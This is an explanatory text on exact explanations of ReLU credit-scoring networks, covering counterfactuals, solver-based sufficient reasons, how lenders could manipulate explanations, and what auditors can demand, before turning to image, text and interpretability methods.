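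The formula fails here because its region contains no approved applicants. The region requires x₂ − x₃ to be more than 1, so the score 2 − 3(x₂ − x₃) is always below −1 there. Every counterfactual for this applicant therefore lies in a region with a different formula. The method can work for someone closer to approval. An applicant with average income, a utilisation of 0.1 and a history of −0.5 scores −0.4, and his formula, 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ + 1, predicts approval at a utilisation of 0. This prediction is exact because he reaches that point without leaving his region.

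Wachter and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a wavy curve of one variable. A person on the curve wants a score of −10 or lower. The tangent at her position predicts that she would reach −10 if the variable were −2.5, but her true score there would be 91.5. Fitting the line over a wider range doesn't help. Two of the lines fitted this way are flat, which implies that her score can't change, and another leads her to a local peak. The nearest value that gives her the score she wants is 2.15.

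Similar failures occur with real data. Heinrich, Krapf and Miethaner (2024), in *EXPLORE*, trained a network to classify fetal health from heart-rate measurements and examined 426 test cases. For 215 of them, LIME's simplified model misrepresented the nearby decision boundaries, and for 75, a newer method, ROLEX, did so too. In one case, slightly fewer contractions would have changed the network's output to "pathological", but ROLEX's approximation had no boundary there. Heinrich and colleagues instead reconstruct the boundaries around a case from the network itself, and their reconstruction is exact if the network uses ReLU units.

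### The smallest change depends on how one measures it

An applicant can also change several features at once, and then there are infinitely many ways to reach approval. Researchers usually look for the smallest change, which requires a measure of size. For the refused applicant, three common measures give three different answers:

| What the search minimises | Income | Utilisation | History |
|---|---|---|---|
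| Sum of the changes | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.67 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Largest single change | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

All three applicants in the table score 0, up to rounding. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes produces the simplest advice, because it puts the whole change into the feature that affects the score most per unit of change. Wachter and colleagues recommend this measure for that reason, with each change divided by the feature's typical spread.

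They show what happens without the rescaling. Their network predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and admission test score. They asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade, and measured the change by squared distance in the original units. For one student, the answer was a grade average of 8.4 instead of 2.7, and for another it was −1.6. The search tended to alter the grade average because its numbers are small. With the recommended measure, only the test score and, for some students, race changed.

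The counterfactuals for the black students changed their race to white, which shows that the network's prediction depended on race. The same network scored the white students, but their counterfactuals left race unchanged. So a lender can't cite a counterfactual that leaves out a protected characteristic as evidence that the characteristic didn't matter.

### Searching with a solver

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by gradient descent. The computer starts from a random input and adjusts it step by step to bring the score to its target while keeping the input close to the applicant's data. This is fast, but it can stop far from the nearest counterfactual or fail to reach the target. *CONFEX* (2025) contrasts gradient descent with mixed-integer programming, which is certain to find the nearest counterfactual if there is one.

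A mixed-integer program is a list of linear conditions in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU network in this form, the lender needs one extra unknown for each hidden unit, a switch δ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Let z be the unit's weighted sum, a its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that z can take. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use four conditions:

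- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For h₁, the weighted sum is x₁ − x₂ + 1, so if every feature lies between −2 and 2, l is −3 and u is 5. When δ = 1, the last condition becomes a ≤ z, and since a ≥ z as well, a must equal z. When δ = 0, the third condition becomes a ≤ 0, so a must be 0. The conditions therefore reproduce the ReLU function exactly. The lender adds the condition that the score is zero or more, and uses the solver to minimise the distance from the applicant.

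Each setting of the switches is one activation pattern. The network is linear within a pattern, so the problem is easy to solve in any one region, but there are many regions. To avoid checking them one at a time, the solver temporarily lets some switches take fractional values. This gives a lower bound on the distance for a whole batch of patterns, and the solver can discard the batch if it has already found a solution closer than that bound.

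Tight bounds l and u make this much faster. If l is above zero, the unit is always on and needs no switch. Mohammadi and colleagues use this by searching very close to the applicant first and doubling the distance until they find a counterfactual. For example, within 0.3 of the refused applicant's values, h₂ can't switch off, so the solver can ignore its switch.

If the solver finishes and finds a change that leads to approval, the lender knows that no change smaller by more than a small preset tolerance would have worked. If it finishes without finding one, no combination of inputs in the stated ranges leads to approval. Verification solvers, which engineers use to prove safety properties of networks, check whether any input within a given distance would be approved. They return either an example or a proof that none exists.

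Finding the nearest counterfactual exactly can be slow. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network, and in the worst case each added unit doubles the work. Mohammadi and colleagues report that an earlier exact method, based on a logic solver, might never finish on a network of 20 units. Their own method handled two layers of ten units on credit, income and criminal-justice data. It found closer counterfactuals than DiCE, a popular gradient-based program, and took less time. DiCE found none for 2 of 500 people in the income data, but it was faster on larger networks. Rounding errors in their solver also made the exact method miss some counterfactuals or return ones that were too far away. The lender can catch a false counterfactual by running the network on it, but has no quick way to check that a true one is the nearest.

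### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees refusal whatever values the other features take in a stated range. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find one as follows:

1. Fix every feature at the applicant's value.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any values of the free features would lead to approval.
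3. If none would, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat with the next feature until each has had its turn.

The result is minimal, meaning that freeing any feature still held fixed would break the guarantee, but it can depend on the order in which features are freed. Suppose every feature of the refused applicant can lie between −2 and 2. If the lender frees income first, the solver finds no approval, because that would take an income of 2.75. Freeing utilisation or history as well would allow approval, so the procedure ends with {utilisation, history}. If the lender frees history first, it ends with {income, utilisation}, because no length of history gets her approved at her present income and utilisation.

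Both reasons are correct. Utilisation appears in both because changing it alone can reverse the decision. The only other minimal way to do so is to change income and history together, so a sufficient reason must also hold at least one of those two fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the general relationship, in which each minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every minimal set of changes that could reverse the decision, and the reverse also holds. A lender that has found all the minimal sufficient reasons can therefore work out all the minimal sets of changes, and vice versa.

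The order in which the lender frees the features determines which reason it finds first, and so whether the applicant hears about her income or her credit history. In the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, freeing pixels from the top left to the bottom right produced explanations made up mostly of pixels at the bottom of the picture, while starting far from the centre produced different, equally valid ones. The lender can report both reasons when there are three features, but with twenty there may be too many to list, and it would then need a rule for choosing among them.

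The range matters just as much. If incomes can go up to 3, then {utilisation, history} no longer guarantees refusal, and only {income, utilisation} is left. If no feature can move by more than 0.3 from the applicant's value, the lender will refuse her for every combination of values in the range, so the minimal sufficient reason is empty. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) therefore includes the size of the range in the definition. For a loan, the range should probably cover real applicants' values. Even then it includes impossible combinations, and ruling those out can make the reasons shorter.

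Fixing features at exact values is also more restrictive than necessary. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) uses inequalities instead. For the refused applicant, {income, utilisation} is sufficient because the network refuses everyone whose utilisation exceeds their income by more than 0.5 (both in standard deviations), however long their history, and hers exceeds it by 0.6. This rule covers more applicants than her two exact values do, and it shows that she is only 0.1 from the point where a longer history could help.

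### How large a network the solvers can handle

A sufficient reason doesn't help an applicant much if it contains most of her file, and on real data it often does. The networks in the 2018 study had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units and took 9 to 32 features as input. On average, a minimal sufficient reason contained 60.5% of the features. For Australian credit card applications, which have 14 features, it contained 8.8 on average and ranged from 1 to 14.

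Finding the smallest possible reason is much harder than finding a minimal one, from which no feature can be dropped. A minimal reason takes one solver call per feature, while the smallest can take exponentially many. Ignatiev and colleagues couldn't find the smallest reasons for all the credit card applications within half an hour. They succeeded on a set of hepatitis records, where the average reason shrank from 11.4 features to 9.4. But the time per patient rose from 0.06 to 2.9 seconds, which seems too long a wait to remove two features.

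By 2026, exact methods had become routine for small networks. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 and 8 units on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features, and explained all 3,755 predictions they tried on a laptop. For each prediction, they computed a minimal set of features to change, new values for them, and a set of other features that, if left unchanged, guarantee the new decision whatever happens to the rest. Each explanation took 0.31 seconds on average and at most 28 seconds. The median counterfactual changed one feature. Wachter-style gradient descent found a valid counterfactual for only 3,357 of the predictions and changed about 20 features on average, although it minimises the size of the changes rather than their number.

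The guarantees were less impressive, leaving on average only 17% of the features free to vary, or 22% after an extra step that moved the counterfactual further from the decision boundary. The refused applicant's case shows why that step helps. At a utilisation of 0.2 she only just passes, so the slightest fall in income or history would lead to another refusal. At −0.75 the lender would approve her whatever her history, as long as her income did not fall.

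De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, say that exact minimal reasons are difficult to compute for networks with more than tens of hidden units, because solvers run out of time. When a solver times out on a feature, the usual procedure keeps that feature in the explanation, as if it had mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead put such features in a separate group labelled unknown, which let them produce useful results for an image network with about 230,000 ReLU units. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, replace the exact solver with quick estimates of how far the output can move. On a network that recognises traffic signs, their method took 7.4 seconds, compared with 185 for an exact method, and produced slightly smaller explanations. The explanation is still guaranteed, but only for tiny changes of at most 0.01 per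 pixel, and it may include pixels it doesn't need.

A credit network with 20 features and two layers of 100 units has far fewer inputs than an image classifier but more units than the networks that Ignatiev and colleagues solved, so the lender would have to try it and count the timeouts. The task would be easier with a network that processes each feature separately and adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) explains such networks with far fewer solver calls, each on a much smaller network.

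### What the applicant can change

An applicant may be unable to act on the nearest counterfactual. Nobody can become younger, and someone with no spare money can't pay down her credit cards. The lender can add such limits to the mixed-integer program as constraints. Mohammadi and colleagues keep yes-or-no features binary and allow only one category at a time, and they can restrict age to increasing. If the refused applicant can't reduce her utilisation, the solver has to raise both income and history. One solution could be an income of 1.0 and a history of 0.5, which means earning 0.6 standard deviations more and waiting five years.

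The lender doesn't know which changes the applicant can make, so it makes sense to offer her several options. Mohammadi and colleagues find them by repeating the search and requiring each new counterfactual to be at least a certain distance from the earlier ones.

A harder problem is that changing one input in real life often changes others. Suppose the lender measures credit history by the average age of her accounts, and she lowers her utilisation to 0.2 by opening a new card with a high limit. The new account lowers her credit history value, say from −0.5 to −0.8. Her score becomes −0.6, and the lender refuses her again, although she did what the counterfactual described. With the shorter history, she would have needed a utilisation of 0.05.

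The connection can also work in her favour. If she pays off her debt over two years, her existing accounts age by 0.4 standard deviations. She then only has to reduce her utilisation to 0.4, a drop of 18 percentage points instead of 24.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the inputs as independent and uses no causal model. They give two reasons for this. First, an applicant can use a counterfactual to look for errors in her file, and errors in different entries are mostly unrelated. Second, an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to a layperson. The first reason is convincing for an applicant who wants to contest a decision. If the lender recorded her utilisation as 1.0 when it was 0.2, correcting that entry changes no others, and the counterfactual shows exactly what the correction would have done.

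It doesn't help someone who wants advice, and giving advice is also one of their three purposes. The second argument shows only that good advice is difficult to give. But a lender doesn't need a complete causal model to do better than assuming the features are independent. It knows that utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, that accounts get a year older each year, and that opening a new account lowers the average account age. It can add these facts to the program as constraints. Where it doesn't know how one feature affects another, it can tell the applicant which values it assumed would stay the same.

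A counterfactual also describes the lender's decision, not the applicant's finances. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts people more if they are Capricorns. If a lender decided this way, "you would have got the loan if you had been born in early January" would be true without being evidence that people born in January repay. Similarly, an applicant who pays off her credit cards with money borrowed from her family may gain the 2.5 points she needs without becoming any more likely to repay.

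The most useful true thing the lender can tell the refused applicant is that it would have approved her with the same income and credit history if her utilisation had been 24 percentage points lower. Increasing income or history never lowers the network's score, so the lender can add that improving either would do no harm. The lender can't promise her the loan next year on that basis unless it also promises to keep using the same network.

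## Testing whether the explanation can be manipulated or changes on retraining

So far, the lender has computed the explanations, chosen the reference applicants and checked its own results. An examiner investigating a discrimination complaint gets those explanations from a company that could lose the case if they reveal too much. She needs to know how much the lender could shape them without lying, and whether the reasons would change if the lender retrained its network.

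### The argument against explanations from an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from the observation that a developer looking for bugs wants a correct explanation, while a bank facing a complaint wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can influence a post hoc explanation through the method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and it can defend most of these choices as reasonable.

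In their experiments on the German Credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions agreed. On records of breast tumours, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

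Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner can check explanations against the model only if she can run it on inputs of her choice. But then she can test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups, and no longer needs the explanations.

The first part of this argument is strong when the lender can choose its own method, as US rules allow. It is weaker against a local linear model, because the coefficients don't depend on settings or reference data, and anyone with the weights will compute the same ones. Bordt and colleagues are probably right that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, but the examiner can verify the model's slope at the applicant's inputs. The lender still controls the shape of the network, though, and ranking the reasons requires a reference point.

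The second part is convincing for discrimination, where approval rates are better evidence than any explanation. But US lenders also have a separate duty to give applicants accurate reasons for credit decisions. Applicants can't run the model to check the reasons in their notices, so an examiner has to check them, regardless of what else she tests.

### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can discriminate openly and still look harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike data from real people. Slack and colleagues built models that detected such inputs and used an unrelated feature to classify them, while deciding purely by race or gender for real people.

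| Data | Records | Real basis of the decision | Real basis displaced from first place, LIME | Same, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,172 | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The models built to deceive LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased models on every test record. The models built to deceive SHAP did so on only 75% to 91% of records, because they sometimes misclassified real records as artificial inputs. The SHAP results are therefore less alarming than they appear in the table.

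A lender can also mislead an examiner without altering its model. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches many short lists of rules, each imitating the model reasonably closely, for one that looks fair. The lender can then present that list as the explanation.

An exact local linear model is not vulnerable to either trick, because it uses no artificial inputs and the examiner can recompute it from the weights. But a lender can still control the coefficients by changing the network itself.

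### Slopes that the data leave undetermined

Suppose the lender's file has a fourth feature, x₄, the share of an applicant's cards that are near their limit. Suppose also that, once standardised, it equals utilisation (x₂) in every record. The lender adds k(x₂ − x₄) to the score, which takes one extra hidden unit in each layer that is always on. The added term is zero for every real applicant, so no score or decision changes, and neither does any measure of accuracy. The refused applicant's coefficients do change:

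| k | Utilisation (x₂) | Cards near limit (x₄) | Credit history (x₃) | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −5 | 3 | −2.5 |

Each row is the exact local linear model of a different network, and the networks all give the same output for any given real applicant. In the second row, utilisation seems to have no effect, and in the third, higher utilisation seems to help. The two features always move together in the records, so the data fix the sum of their coefficients at −3 but not how that sum is divided between them.

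Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If the data vary in far fewer directions than there are features, then for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any chosen gradient. They illustrate this with a bank's logistic regression that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and changes the weights to 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Every score stays the same, but gender now looks unimportant compared with the two financial features.

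Ranking the features by coefficient size would mislead an auditor, but looking up gender's coefficient would still give 0.9. The bank could reduce that coefficient to zero only if it had another column that tracks gender, such as the applicant's title, and moved the weight there, as in the table.

Anders and colleagues also trained image networks whose explanation maps took the shape of the number 42. The networks' outputs hardly changed, and their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The same altered network produced misleading maps under several explanation methods, including integrated gradients.

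Loan files probably leave less room for this manipulation than images do. An image has thousands of redundant pixels, while a file with 20 columns has few directions in which no applicants differ. Columns are also rarely perfectly correlated. If x₂ and x₄ typically differed by 0.1, setting k to 5 would shift a typical score by 0.5, which would change some decisions and could be noticed. The risk is greatest when one column can be calculated from another, such as annual income from monthly income.

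The lender has more freedom if it only needs to keep its decisions the same. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two classifiers can make the same decision on every input and still have completely different gradients, except very close to the decision boundary. In the account-age example, a replacement network's score could fall from −1 for a new account to −2 at five years, rise to 0 at six, and match the original after that. It would refuse the same people, but the coefficient for the two-year-old account would be −0.2 instead of 0. An auditor who compared the scores as well as the decisions would notice the replacement.

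Someone can also manipulate an explanation by changing only the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the explanation of a dog picture look like that of a cat picture, with changes to the photograph that were barely visible and left the network's output almost the same. This works because a small change can move the input across boundaries between regions. Lenders don't usually invent inputs, but they may choose which day to read a card balance, and near a boundary that choice can change an applicant's coefficients.

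### Defences

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which real data vary. They estimate these directions from the applicant's nearest neighbours in the training data, or with a second neural network if the data are too sparse. In the example with x₂ and x₄, both features then get −1.5 in every row of the table. In their image experiments, Anders and colleagues had much less success when they trained networks specifically to manipulate the corrected explanations.

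Grouping x₂ and x₄ when computing Shapley values gives similar protection, because the added term then stays at zero in every combination. The auditor can require this grouping for any columns that are nearly copies of each other.

Both defences hide accurate information about the model. If the applicant could reduce the number of cards near their limit without changing her overall utilisation, only the original coefficients would predict her new score. The auditor should therefore compute both versions of the coefficients and look more closely at those columns if the two differ greatly.

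Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing the network before computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU with a softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which rounds off the bend. They find that values of β around 1 work well. With β = 1, applicants to the account-age network with accounts of 3.9 and 4.1 years would get coefficients of about 0.24 and 0.26 instead of 0 and 0.5. Smoothing makes the explanation harder to manipulate through small changes in the input, but neither smoothed coefficient is correct for the network that made the decision, so they are better used as a second check than as the explanation.

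### Networks of equal accuracy can give different reasons

The slopes that the data don't determine also vary without any manipulation, because training starts from random weights. Consider a simple linear score that uses x₂ and x₄, whose weights must total −3. Since the two features are equal in every record, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.4 and −0.2, they end at −1.2 and −1.8. If they start at −0.5 and 0.7, they end at −2.1 and −0.9. The first model penalises an applicant mainly for cards near their limit, and the second mainly for utilisation, but they give every past applicant the same score.

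Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, would gradually close that gap. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained sets of 1,000 ReLU networks on financial data without weight decay, changing only the starting weights. Equally good networks often gave inconsistent explanations, but a lender that used weight decay might see less disagreement.

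Black and colleagues measured how much explanations disagreed between networks of similar accuracy on German Credit. On average, the networks shared fewer than two of the five features that most influenced a prediction, as measured by gradients. The dataset has only 1,000 borrowers, which leaves much of a network's behavior undetermined.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of retraining a model and rerunning SHAP on the same model. Retraining generally had the larger effect on small datasets, and rerunning SHAP had the larger effect on large ones. For a network that uses attention, on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs of SHAP disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. Each run drew a new reference sample of 100 people. On German Credit, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

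A lender can remove the variation between runs by fixing its reference group and computing the Shapley values exactly. Local coefficients don't have this variation. But agreement between runs is not enough. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the sample with a few typical profiles, the runs agreed much better, but their top three often differed from the one computed on the full data.

Retraining can also change the decision itself. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh et al., 2026) simulated a developer who trains thousands of models and keeps whichever one gives the desired answer for a particular person. Even when the model's prediction error had to be within 1% of a good-faith model's, the decision could be reversed for 12.8% of applicants in FICO's home-equity data and 48.5% in German Credit. Further checks on ranking, calibration and the treatment of groups reduced these figures to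 9.3% and 35.0%. A lender that only wanted a more respectable reason for the same refusal would presumably find one more easily, because it wouldn't need to change the decision.

Retraining can also help an auditor who suspects that past loan officers mislabelled some borrowers. Kim and colleagues change a few labels in the training data, retrain the network, and see whether one person's prediction reverses. They tested this on more than 1,100 cases from seven datasets. To interpret a reversal, the auditor would need to know how often retraining on the original labels also reverses the prediction.

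The usual remedy for unstable explanations is to combine several networks. Black and colleagues had ten networks vote and withheld the prediction when the vote was too close, which happened for 1% to 5% of cases on most of their datasets. Ordinary ensembles of this kind roughly doubled the agreement between explanations. Ley and colleagues also added slightly altered copies of each network, or networks on a path between two trained ones. With the same number of trained networks, combining these ideas improved agreement by up to five times as much as simple averaging did.

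To keep explanations exact, the lender should average the networks' scores instead of counting votes or averaging probabilities. The average of ten ReLU networks' scores is the score of a larger ReLU network, whose coefficients are the averages of the ten networks' coefficients. But its formula changes wherever any of the ten networks' formulas changes, so it typically holds over a smaller range of inputs.

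### Disclosure and trade secrets

Exact coefficients reveal part of the model. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep* that some early attempts to copy networks relied on the networks' gradients. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that giving people more explanations, and more varied ones, will eventually risk revealing the whole model.

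This is a reason to give different people different amounts of detail, but not to keep the formula from everyone. An applicant needs a few accurate reasons and perhaps a counterfactual, while an auditor needs the weights and can be bound to keep them confidential. Similarly, EU firms must show disputed trade secrets to an authority or a court.

### What an auditor should ask for

Chou and colleagues compare two ways of getting a desired result: editing a trained model's parameters, and training many models and choosing a convenient one. What an auditor can detect depends on what she receives, with each row adding to the one above:

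| The auditor receives | Edited parameters | Convenient choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| The ability to test inputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| A plan registered before training | Detected | Detected |

Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards on high-stakes models, along with 11 court rulings. In most of the fields covered, including credit scoring, an authority or court can demand data or code in at least some cases. None of the fields requires a plan to be registered in advance, although some researchers register one voluntarily. Chou and colleagues accept that such plans suit a single analysis better than a model that a company keeps updating, and they recommend dated versions for those models.

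An auditor of a ReLU network could therefore ask for the following:

1. **The weights, and a dated copy of every version used.** She should rescore a sample of past applications and confirm that the results match the lender's records. Otherwise the lender could answer a complaint with a network that it trained afterwards.
2. **The training data and code.** Rerunning the code with the recorded random seed should produce the same network, apart from small numerical differences. If the data must stay private, Chou and colleagues suggest a proof of training, which shows that the weights could have come from a genuine training run. It does not show that the lender chose the data or the model honestly.
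3. **A record of the models that the lender tried, and its rule for choosing among them.** It is best if the lender wrote the rule down before training.
4. **The means to recompute the explanations herself.** She should calculate the local linear models and Shapley values with her own software and a reference group that she has checked, then compare them with the notices that went out. She should look up the coefficient of every protected feature and likely proxy, however low it ranks, and repeat the calculation with near-duplicate columns grouped.
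5. **Several retrained networks.** She could train 20 with different random seeds, discard any that are clearly less accurate, and count how often each reason on a notice reappears.

In the last check, if "credit utilisation" is a leading reason in 19 of the 20 networks, the applicant can be fairly sure that the reason does not depend on chance in training. If it appears in only six, the notice may still be accurate, because the lender owes her the reasons from the network it used to refuse her. But the auditor should ask why the lender chose that network, and whether any of the other, equally accurate networks would have approved her.

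## Explaining decisions made from images and text

The coefficient of income or postcode is useful to an auditor because each of these features means something by itself, unlike a single input to a network that processes X-rays or text. For a chest X-ray, a ReLU network's local linear model gives an exact coefficient for every pixel. It might show that brightening one pixel slightly raises the pneumonia score by 0.002, but this does not help a doctor or a patient. The same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung tissue in the next, and doctors look for patterns, such as a cloudy patch, that spread over thousands of pixels.

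Text has the same problem. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, which is a list of 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B. These numbers have no names, and a writer can only replace the whole word, not slightly change one of its numbers.

### Training for readable pixel coefficients

Exact coefficients can become hard to read, as Chu and colleagues' tests of OpenBox on pictures of clothing show. On the easy task of telling ankle boots from bags, the ReLU network's coefficients clearly highlighted parts such as the ankle and heel. On the harder task of telling coats from pullovers, the network's coefficients were cluttered, though its test accuracy was 0.868. Logistic regression had readable coefficients, which highlighted the collar and chest of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, but its accuracy was only 0.839.

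Chu and colleagues then trained a network with no negative weights and few nonzero ones. Its coefficients again highlighted the collar, chest and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 0.867, so the constraints barely reduced accuracy. The constraints probably help because each coefficient is a sum over many paths through the network. Negative weights let large contributions partly cancel, which can give neighbouring pixels opposite signs. The network has a separate output for each class, so a bright pixel can still count for either a coat or a pullover.

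However, the constrained network was almost linear. One activation region held 7,874 of the 8,000 training pictures, and that region's linear formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Even if the formula misclassified the other 126, it would be correct on about 88% of the training set, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression. A better-fitted linear model might therefore have achieved much of the network's advantage.

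The constrained coefficients helped to explain mistakes, such as a pullover that the network classified as a coat with high confidence because it had a white collar and dark shoulders. But a person has to recognise the highlighted pixels as a collar, and Chu and colleagues themselves judged how readable the explanations were. The clothes in these pictures are also centred and similar in size, so a collar always covers roughly the same pixels, while patients' lungs are less closely aligned from one image to the next.

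### B-cos networks

*B-cos networks* go further by changing what each unit computes. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum w·x. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1, which gives ŵ, and computes

(ŵ·x) × |cos θ|^(B−1)

where θ is the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a number that the developer chooses. With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2 and an input of length 1, the output is 1 if the weights point in the same direction as the input, but only 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart, where the weighted sum would be 0.5.

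The output of a B-cos unit can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only when the weights match the input's pattern. *B-cos Networks* (2022) uses this limit to make the explanation readable. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, which pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. For any one picture, the whole network's output for a class equals the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a coefficient. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graph networks, points out that ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly, but that their coefficients do not generally line up with the input. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) applies the design to the main types of image network.

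The B-cos coefficients are not a local linear model, though, because the factor |cos θ|^(B−1) also depends on the input. The contributions sum exactly to the output, but they do not show how it would change if the image changed. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (1, 1) has an output of 0.71, all of which the coefficients attribute to the first input. Yet setting the second input to zero raises the output to 1.

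Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, tested the design on medical images. In standard B-cos networks, layers that shrink the image by skipping positions caused a distracting grid pattern in the maps of chest X-rays. Arya and colleagues removed the grid by filtering out fine detail before each of these layers. They then compared ordinary and B-cos versions of the same network on a pneumonia dataset, averaging the results of 15 training runs. The table shows the results for one of their two filters, with and without oversampling, which repeats examples of the rarer class during training. Recall is the share of true pneumonia cases that the network detected.

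| Training | Network | Accuracy | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With oversampling | Ordinary | 83.5% | 50.6% | 0.833 |
| | B-cos | 79.9% | 77.5% | 0.871 |
| Without oversampling | Ordinary | 83.4% | 56.1% | 0.835 |
| | B-cos | 84.1% | 56.1% | 0.877 |

The gain in recall that Arya and colleagues emphasise disappears without oversampling. The gain in AUC remains, but it depended on training with heavily altered copies of the images. Without any altered copies, the ordinary network had the higher AUC. These results suggest that the B-cos design reduces performance little, if at all.

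The maps are harder to judge. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, covering about 12% of the image. About 21% of the positive evidence in the filtered maps fell inside these boxes, which is more than an even spread would give, but most of it fell outside. Removing the grid raised another measure of overlap from 4.7% to 9.6% but lowered the share of evidence inside the boxes from 24% to about 21%.

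The maps can be faithful even when they overlap little with the boxes, because the network may use tissue outside them. If it does, a map that highlighted only the boxes would look plausible but be wrong. But a doctor who sees evidence scattered across the chest still has to guess what the network responded to.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Concept-based explanations describe a decision in terms that a doctor already uses. To measure how much "fluid in the lungs" affects a network's pneumonia score, a researcher can proceed as follows:

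1. Collect X-rays with and without fluid, run the network on them, and record the outputs of one hidden layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its weights give a direction in the hidden layer that stands for fluid.
3. For a new patient, calculate how fast the score changes as the hidden layer's outputs move in that direction.

In a ReLU network, the third step is exact for small changes, because the remaining layers also have a local linear model. Suppose the layer has two units, with coefficients of 2 and −1 for this patient, and the direction for fluid is (0.6, 0.8). The score then rises by 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit of movement in that direction.

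The label "fluid" is much less certain than the arithmetic. If most of the X-rays showing fluid came from portable bedside scanners, the direction may partly represent the scanner. The result is also a rate of change, so it can be large for a patient who has no fluid.

A concept bottleneck network avoids the last problem by first estimating each named finding, then computing the score only from those estimates. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see the new score. A lender could use the same structure for text. A language model might read an applicant's bank statements and count late rent payments, and a small ReLU network could use the count as an ordinary feature. The applicant can check the count against her own records without knowing how the language model produced it. The main drawback is that people have to choose the concepts and label examples of each, and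 the network may be less accurate if they leave out an important one.

### Sparse features and circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes internally, without choosing in advance which concepts to look for. Studying hidden units one at a time is difficult because many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

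A possible reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. For example, two units can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, the measurement along its direction is 1 and along each of the others is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When two features are present, the measurement along each of their directions is only 0.5, and when all three are present, they cancel out. This arrangement therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

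If this is right, researchers should look for directions instead of units. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how this idea led to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn a long list of directions and approximate each set of hidden outputs as a sum of a few of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, reports the features this approach found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

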